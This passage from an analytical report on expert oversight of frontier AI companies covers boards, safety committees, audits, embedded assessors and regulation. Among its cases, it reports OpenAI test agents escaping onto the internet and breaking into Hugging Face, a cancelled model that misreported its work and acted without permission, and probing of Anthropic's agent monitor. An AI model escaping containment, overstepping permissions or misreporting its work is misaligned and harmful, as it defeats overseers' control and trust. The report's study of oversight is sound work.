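The board had much less success with a change that mattered more to Meta's leaders. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He argued that Meta had been removing too much content. The board sharply criticised the changes in April, but Meta continued with them. Later that year Meta asked the board which factors to weigh when extending Community Notes beyond the United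 States. Under that system, users add context to each other's posts. The request gave the board a say in how Meta carried out a policy that the board had played no visible part in choosing.

In 2026 the board's money began to run short. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned to cut it again in 2027 and 2028, and might then end it. The board's staff expected more layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases. In May the board's co-chair announced new money that would keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. That is less than half of one year's funding under Meta's 2024 promise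 of at least $30 million a year for three years.

Platformer's sources connected the cuts with Meta's move towards automated moderation and its spending on AI infrastructure. There is no good evidence that Meta was punishing the board for its criticism. But the trust protects only the money already in it, so members who want the board to survive past 2028 still need Meta's goodwill. They also need Meta's consent to take on other clients. The board wants to work with AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents, and Tolomia reports that Meta has not moved forward with those changes.

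The founding member writing in Just Security says that depending on Meta's money has not compromised the board's independence, and the board's public attack on the 2025 policy supports this. But an independent board can still shrink, and a smaller one will hear fewer cases.

### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board was legally Altman's principal, not his adviser, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. But the directors depended on managers for information, as part-time overseers usually do. One of the four, Tasha McCauley, later testified that the directors were not confident they knew enough to make informed decisions, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk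 OpenAI feud*.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week. McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who had also voted to dismiss him, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, a third director who had voted for the dismissal, was still on the board when the dispute came up in court in 2026, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*.

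In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority but little real authority. They could choose the chief executive but could not make anyone work for the new one. If most of the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with valuable code and few people who knew how to develop it. The directors also gave employees almost no explanation, so people who might have agreed with them had little basis for doing so.

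A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their powers in removing Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products were not behind the decision. The directors' complaint was about trust, which bears on safety because overseers who cannot trust what managers report cannot judge safety either. But the employees who opposed the removal were not rejecting a specific warning about a dangerous model, so this was not a clear test of whether a board can act on safety concerns.

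### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's current safety committee has a narrower power than the one the company's directors used in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, managers would brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and it could join the full board in delaying a release.

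The committee's powers became firmer when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security.
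- It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even for a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors receive.
- In safety decisions, its members may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The last of these terms makes the members more like trustees than advisers. Their remit is also broad. Kolter told the Associated Press (in Fortune, 2025) that it covered all the safety problems of widely used AI systems as well as threats to humanity's existence. One example in the interview was harm to users' mental health, so the committee could arguably have stopped erotic chats. It is not publicly known whether the committee considered them.

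In late 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever delayed or blocked a release, UNB reported. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for more data had held up models in many other cases. He added that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who monitor the restructuring, quotes this testimony.

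Kolter's account is the best evidence so far that an expert body can slow down a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. But the two delays might have lasted a few days or several months, and OpenAI has not explained them. A lack of resistance from managers could mean that they respected the committee, or that the committee, like the congressional chair Wilbur Mills, rarely asked for anything that would be refused.

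The committee's members work part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The 2025 agreement requires the company to lend the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs, but a committee that borrows staff from the company it oversees may hear the company's existing views. The members' other roles also overlap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all the foundation's directors at the time of the restructuring, except Kolter, would also sit on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

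In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI then took a week to realise that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

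It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the early warning signs. Its formal remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it probably had the authority to stop the tests. But a right to see what the company's board sees is of little use when managers have not recognised the problem. Release decisions are easier to oversee than the hundreds of daily decisions about testing, because each release gives the company an obvious moment to ask for approval. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

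The campaigners had also pointed out that Kolter was still the only OpenAI director who served solely on the nonprofit's board, although OpenAI had agreed to appoint another by late October 2026. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would join its board and the committee, and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. His appointment gives the committee a second AI specialist who has no seat on the company's board.

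### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had also been one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and come from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The directors oversee the company, while the trust does not review models or approve releases.

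Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which in Gailmard and Patty's model would discourage them from putting effort into learning about the company. But their fellow trustees decide who stays, so Anthropic's managers cannot drop a critic the way Kennedy dropped his vaccine advisers.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the seven-member board when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. There is no public record that the trust has removed a director or opposed Anthropic's leaders. That could reflect agreement, caution or disputes that stayed private. Yoshino and Lemos complain that the trust works "in near-total opacity" and that its governing agreement is not public.

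In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment not to train or release models until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist argued that it no longer made sense for one company to make such promises alone if its competitors were racing ahead. The trustees' reaction is not publicly known, though it would be good evidence of how much they matter, since the trust exists to influence long-range questions like this one.

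Documents that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, show the limits of the trust's power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect a majority of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

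Shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic says it included this provision because the trust is an experiment that might need correcting. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the trustees are less secure than their majority on the board suggests, and their position depends partly on employees, who at OpenAI defeated the directors in 2023.

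Because a single shareholder, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's board, the Nasdaq stock exchange exempts the company from its usual rule that independent directors choose board candidates. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust still elects its own directors, but an arrangement meant to make the board more independent has had the side effect of letting a manager help choose candidates.

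### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release in October. Its own researchers had found problems in testing, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release. It was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

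Several things made this objection easier to accept than the well-being council's. Managers did not have to rely on the researchers' opinion, because test results compared the model with its predecessor, whereas the council was predicting how people might feel after months of erotic conversation, which nobody had measured. The faults also threatened the product, since customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier had also shown what could happen when OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions.

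The case does not show that safety staff can defeat leaders who want to go ahead. There is no report that Altman or other executives fought the decision, and it is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. The cancellation also delayed OpenAI less than it might have, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

### Power, money, employees or publicity?

The disputes in which the outcome is known compare as follows:

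| Dispute | Objectors' power over the decision | Employees and investors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's directors against Altman (2023) | Could dismiss him | Against the directors | Altman returned within days |
| Axon's ethics board against Taser drones (2022) | Advice only | Views unclear | Axon paused the project |
| Oversight Board against Meta's new content rules (2025) | Advice only | Views unclear | Meta kept the rules |
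| OpenAI's council against erotic chats (2026) | Advice only | Many shared the objections | OpenAI shelved the plan |
| Safety committee's requests for delay (by May 2026) | Could halt a release | Views unclear | OpenAI accepted, by Kolter's account |
| Safety staff against GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Part of management | Researchers raised the concerns | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Legal power makes a difference when an expert body's request is modest, even though it was not enough for the directors in 2023 and the well-being council got its way without any. Meta follows its board's rulings on individual posts because it agreed to be bound by them. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, and managers cannot treat that committee's requests the way they treated the council's advice.

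Employees seem to matter more than legal power in the largest disputes, but only when enough of them act together. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she left in 2024 after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams. OpenAI carried on without those specialists, but it could not have done so in the same way if it had lost 700 of its 770 employees.

These cases don't show whether employees acted out of loyalty, financial interest, or both. In November 2023, many OpenAI employees expected to sell shares at a high price, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Current and former employees still own part of the company, so a safety objection that threatens its value also threatens their savings. Experts who rely on staff support should expect less of it when the safe choice is expensive.

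Axon retreated after its board objected in public, but Meta did not. Axon's plan was a few days old and had appalled many people, while Zuckerberg had publicly committed himself to a policy with powerful political supporters. Publicity probably works mainly by influencing people the company needs, such as customers, investors and employees. None of these expert bodies has the varied outside supporters that Carpenter found the most independent American agencies had.

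How much a company would lose by doing what its experts ask may explain as much as any of these four factors. OpenAI could delay a model, or replace it with a better one two months later, and lose fairly little. Giving up its chief executive threatened the whole company. So far there is no public case of a frontier AI developer obeying a safety body's order to hold back a model long enough to lose its lead over competitors.

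The public record is also incomplete, and could make expert bodies look more or less effective than they are. The public learned of Kolter's two delays because Musk sued, and of the well-being council's defeat in January because insiders talked to a newspaper. Other committees may have quietly stopped dangerous releases, or may have kept silent after their objections were overruled.

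## What expert review has been proposed for frontier AI?

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

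Few of the frameworks provided for independent oversight. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board receives safety reports but has no dedicated committee, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Seven of the 12, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Its framework mentions independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether the auditors would assess the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedures.

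None of the 12 companies had promised to let outside reviewers write their reports independently and without suppression, so all of them scored zero on that criterion.

These scores measure written promises, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that ambitious promises may be easier for companies with less advanced models, which face less pressure to carry them out. Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show outsiders unredacted documents.

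A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each point would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. It would score only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance methods from other industries, while good ways to measure the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If so, reviewers will find it easier to check a company's governance than the safety of its models.

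Researchers have proposed four main designs for expert review:

| Design | Who chooses and pays the reviewers | What they see | Who reads their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Usually the company | What managers bring to them | The company, and the public if the board may publish |
| Internal audit | The board of directors, from the company's budget | Potentially everything, including code and logs | The board of directors |
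| Outside audit | Usually the company, under rules to protect independence | Confidential records and systems, with deeper access for stronger assurance | Directors and sometimes regulators in full, the public in summary |
| Embedded assessors | The company agrees to host them | What employees doing similar work see | The public, in detailed reports with limited redactions |

Only an ethics board with binding powers could stop a release by itself. The other reviewers would have to persuade somebody who can, usually the board of directors.

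### Ethics boards

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier made an early proposal in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). They set out five choices for a company: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. They acknowledged that several earlier boards had failed and hoped that more careful design would prevent further failures. These choices can produce bodies as different as Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's well-being council.

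Members of an ethics board usually have careers elsewhere, so they are more likely to disagree with the company than to start favouring its interests. The greater danger is that the company will ignore the board or close it, as Google closed its council after nine days. Giving the board binding powers would help, but it would also give the company a reason to keep the board's remit narrow.

Members who meet a few times a year also depend on what managers tell them. They can object to armed drones or erotic chats based on a description, but they would be much less likely to notice that a company had stopped checking what its AI agents were doing.

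### Internal audit

Internal auditors are better placed to notice such things. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which a chief audit executive would identify the company's main risks and propose a plan for what to examine over the coming months. The board of directors would approve the plan and receive the results.

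The auditors could examine the company's models, the systems around them, and its governance. They would ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether filters reliably block harmful answers. They would check that access controls, activity logs and incident response work in practice. They would also look at who can approve a release, who can override a safeguard, and how a worried employee can reach someone senior.

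Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. It also requires scarce specialists and can hold up a release. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer, but they reveal less about the model itself. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. They suggest auditing different parts of the company at different intervals.

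A company can employ all its auditors directly, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal chief who brings in outside specialists. The company's own staff could then handle the most sensitive material, while the outsiders would add expertise and credibility. The company could limit leaks by giving auditors access for a fixed time or having them work in a secure room.

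They also discuss objections Schuett raised in 2024, that audits could slow releases, that few auditors understand frontier models, and that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders. They respond to the first two largely by suggesting that a company start small. It can begin with the checks its models and security currently require, schedule them away from release dates, and add more as methods improve.

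The objection about independence is harder to answer because internal auditors may own shares in the company and hope for promotion, which makes capture more likely than with outsiders. Reporting to the board protects them only if the directors are independent of the managers, and most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board. Captured auditors could, without lying, spend their time confirming that staff had completed the right forms and leave others to check whether the safeguards work.

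Internal auditors could also come to disagree with managers over time. They have their own professional standards, and those who stay for years would know the company's weaknesses better than almost anyone. A board that wants this knowledge has to protect the chief auditor's job, because otherwise the managers can wait for a more agreeable successor.

### Outside audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the public has good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. They propose that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. The auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

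The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also cover systems that a company uses only internally. Auditors might examine a model's inner workings and training records, the company's use of computing power, and the minutes of safety decisions. They could also interview staff.

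Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and consider the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

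These grades would make a favourable report easier to interpret. A report that finds no serious problem is weak evidence of safety if the company could easily have hidden one. Similarly, the minister in the tunnel example would learn nothing from a panel that always recommends opening the tunnel.

Each conclusion would lapse when the assumptions behind it stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Directors and executives would receive the full report, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version.

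Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from companies that sell them AI, and they hope insurers will take an interest in audits too. A developer with an unfavourable audit might then lose contracts or pay more for insurance, though the audit would not by itself stop a release.

The weak point is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose three in ten competent auditors would approve a doubtful safeguard. A developer that hires one at random has a 30% chance of approval. If it first asks three auditors for their views and hires the most lenient, the chance rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³), even though every auditor has given an honest opinion. There are also few frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a large part of its business.

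Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that prevent this kind of shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent study of payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also want the auditors supervised by a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

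Such a body would make honest reports more likely, since auditors could lose something by being lenient. But Gujarat introduced checks on auditors together with random assignment and central payment, so there is little evidence that supervision would be enough while developers still choose their auditors. Unless selection and payment also change, auditors seem more likely to be captured by developers than to disagree with them.

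### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models through a remote connection before release. They could not see how a developer supervises the AI agents working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent assessors access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's own offices. Nuclear power stations, banks and food factories already have inspectors on site.

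Two trials took place in 2026. In March, an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even on site, their investigation was limited by what OpenAI let them use and how many people they could send.

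Charnock and colleagues recommend a much more extensive review. Assessors would work continuously and examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would see the same information as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request for anything else.

The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the assessors would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would also publish a response, and one of its senior employees would be accountable for it.

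Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board of directors or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This could remedy a weakness of those bodies, which learn about most problems from managers. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, an assessor with a direct line to OpenAI's committee could have told it about the early warning signs. Charnock and colleagues would eventually like the worst of these concerns to go to the government as well.

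Companies may hesitate to give assessors access because assessors could come across trade secrets, even by accident. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can vet assessors, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and restrict what they take off the premises. They add that sensitive systems may be safer if assessors examine them on site rather than remotely. They suggest that companies worried about lawsuits or embarrassment agree in advance on how to publish findings and what to do if a court demands them. Standard contracts and a staff member assigned to help assessors would reduce the cost.

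Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded assessors on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

Embedded assessors would face pressure both to side with the company and to disagree with it. Like the officials on COREPER, they would work intensely with the same people every day and might come to share their outlook. Some may want jobs at the company, and all would need its continued cooperation. But they would also know enough to object convincingly, and their quarterly reports would reach an audience the company does not control.

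Assessors seem more likely to end up serving the company's interests if it can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and more likely to disagree with its leaders if they have a fixed contract and the right to publish. Replacing individual assessors from time to time would reduce their attachment to the company, but some of their knowledge would be lost.

### A trial review of a Google DeepMind safety case

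Reviewers who work only from published documents have no special access that a developer could withdraw. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a review can achieve. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers.

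Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, which adds up to about four months of full-time work. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Each first read the document alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then divided up the argument, checked its logic and sources, and criticised each other's findings.

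The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to use. This is a recognised way to offset the bias of a company's own authors, who naturally look for evidence that they are right. It also gives the reviewers a known bias, which readers have to take into account. The company and its reviewers resemble the two opposed experts in the cheap-talk models, except that here readers can inspect the reasons on both sides.

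The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind might already have had. The published documents did not explain which employees would use the model or how the company would supervise its use. They did not define severe harm either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's evidence supported narrower claims than DeepMind had made. They also found that the document fell well short of what industries such as aviation and nuclear power would expect. They praised its clarity and said its weaknesses reflected the state of the whole field.

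This disagreement was partly about facts and partly about how much proof a developer must provide. The reviewers judged the document as a justification for putting a system into use, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had written it as research. If it was research, the two sides may have disagreed much less about the model's danger than the review suggests.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The review stopped after that single round. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the document early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

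Reviewers in this position are free to disagree with the company, since it neither chose them nor controls their access. For the same reason, the company can easily ignore them. As long as publishing safety cases is voluntary, even complete outsiders depend somewhat on the goodwill of the companies they review, which gives them a reason to be gentle. Barrett and colleagues worried that criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all, and said they had taken care to be constructive.

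### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use.
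- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

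For most of the six, this would be a considerable change from what their safety frameworks contained when Stelling and colleagues scored them:

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% or less | 0% |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Each company hires its own auditor. None of the four layers, as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), gives the auditor power to stop a release, and the law firm mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

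The risk of capture is high because the companies choose and pay their auditors and have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they make those standards easy to meet, an auditor could apply them honestly and still find little to criticise. The deadline adds to the risk, because a company with four weeks to hire an auditor may well choose a firm it already knows.

The day before the signing, experts and former government evaluators had voiced a similar concern about Anthropic and OpenAI. They told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

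The accord partly answers this criticism by acknowledging that it may make sense to turn these measures into law over time. Voluntary arrangements can also begin sooner than legal ones, and they create teams and committees that a later law could strengthen. The board committees are the most promising part because their members, if independent of the managers, could acquire the knowledge and the habit of asking questions that made some older bodies difficult to control.

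### Audits required by law

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with it (Charnock and colleagues). According to Crowell & Moring, California adopted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

A company that is legally required to have audits can't cancel them when they become inconvenient. But developers still hire their own auditors under the Illinois law, so it does more to ensure that audits happen than to keep auditors independent. California's process could help if it excludes auditors who are too lenient as well as unqualified ones.

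The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

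The same code requires companies to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board of directors or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as one way to do this. European rules therefore let companies choose their reviewers but give the AI Office grounds to object if the reviewers are not independent or experienced enough.

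### The EU's scientific panel

The EU also has an expert body that no developer appoints. In June 2026 the Commission chose 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. They serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. No country may have more than three citizens on the panel, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*.

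The panel's most distinctive power is to send the AI Office a formal warning, which the AI Act calls a qualified alert. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or meets the legal conditions for stricter supervision. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. The panel cannot fine a company or stop a release itself.

After a special meeting on 9 October, the scientific panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in late November, describes this work and mentions no alert.

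This arrangement gives the panel the help of an authority that companies have to answer, which most outside reviewers lack. The panel still depends on the AI Office for much of its information. Members can suggest topics for future work, but they discuss them with the AI Office first.

The panel serves the Commission, but it is quite possible that the two will disagree. Members have scientific reputations to protect, while the Commission must also weigh law and politics. An alert would put a disagreement on record and make it harder for the Commission to do nothing, especially if the public learned of it. But members who want a second term may hesitate to embarrass the people who decide on it. A two-year term also gives members little time to build the knowledge and shared identity that made some older committees independent.

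### Too few reviewers, and too few standards

The panel could be captured through its members' other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists seven of the members as authors, including its lead author, Miles Brundage. It lists two of the seven as staff of METR and Apollo Research, organisations that test developers' models. People from the same small field therefore design audits, carry them out and advise the regulator.

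Panel members whose employers need access to developers' models may find it awkward to criticise those developers. These ties do not show that anyone is biased, and a panel without such members would know much less. The AI Office faces a similar difficulty with its scoring system. It presented the proposed system to experts from 19 organisations, chosen partly for their experience evaluating AI models, and some of these organisations may later want good scores themselves.

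Supporters of outside review agree that qualified people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several grades and specialisms, and suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. They also want legal protection for people who audit AI systems in good faith and follow good practice. Gomez and colleagues note that specialists in computer security and governance already have many of the skills needed to audit those areas, so AI experts could concentrate on the models.

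The DeepMind review partly supports both sides of this argument. Reviewers new to safety cases helped produce a detailed critique, but members with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more of the problems on a first reading. Reviewing a single document took three months, nearly as long as the average interval between major releases.

More reviewers would still have few settled standards to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that scientists have no stable consensus on how to manage these risks, partly because the technology changes so fast. Most existing standards date from when each AI system did only one kind of task. Two competent reviewers could therefore study the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and a company could prefer the one who agreed with it.

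One response is to start with questions that have clearer answers, such as whether a company has done what it promised. Anthropic's framework already commits it to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine both. The narrower check is still useful when a company makes precise promises. But most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and an auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise worded like that.

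## Who should prevail when experts and principal disagree?

Leaders may reject expert reviewers' advice even when the reviewers have good access and clear standards. Who should then have the last word depends largely on what the reviewers were appointed to do.

### The case for the principal

The simplest reason to let a minister overrule a panel is that voters can remove the minister. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) points out that elected politicians can give an expert body their powers but not their legitimacy. He counts this loss of legitimacy as a cost of delegation, and sometimes the largest. In the 17th century, John Locke went further, arguing that a legislature may not delegate its power to make laws at all, because it only holds that power on the people's behalf. Majone notes that constitutional practice abandoned this rule long ago, even in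 the United States.

Ministers also have to consider matters outside the experts' field. A pollution rule may eliminate jobs, and blocking a merger may harm an industry the government wants to support. Majone thinks only politicians who answer to voters should settle such conflicts. In the tunnel example, the engineers know most about the ventilation, but they have no special knowledge of how a delay would affect the towns waiting for trains.

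Experts may also present a value judgement as a finding. Suppose the engineers estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal fire in the tunnel each year, consider that too high, and tell the minister only that the tunnel is unsafe. Their job is to estimate the risk, not to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the minister cannot separate their estimate from their judgement.

Majone raised a similar problem at a European Commission seminar. He said that scientists' choices largely determined the next stage of risk analysis, and that the Commission lacked the expertise to judge them. If something went wrong, it would be unclear who was responsible. His remedy was to make the head of the expert agency, typically a former scientist, responsible for the whole process.

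These arguments are strongest for elected governments. A chief executive answers to directors and, through them, usually to investors, who may profit from a risk that falls on other people. The chief executive may still know more than a safety panel about subjects other than safety, but cannot claim to speak for the public.

### Bodies created to bind their creators

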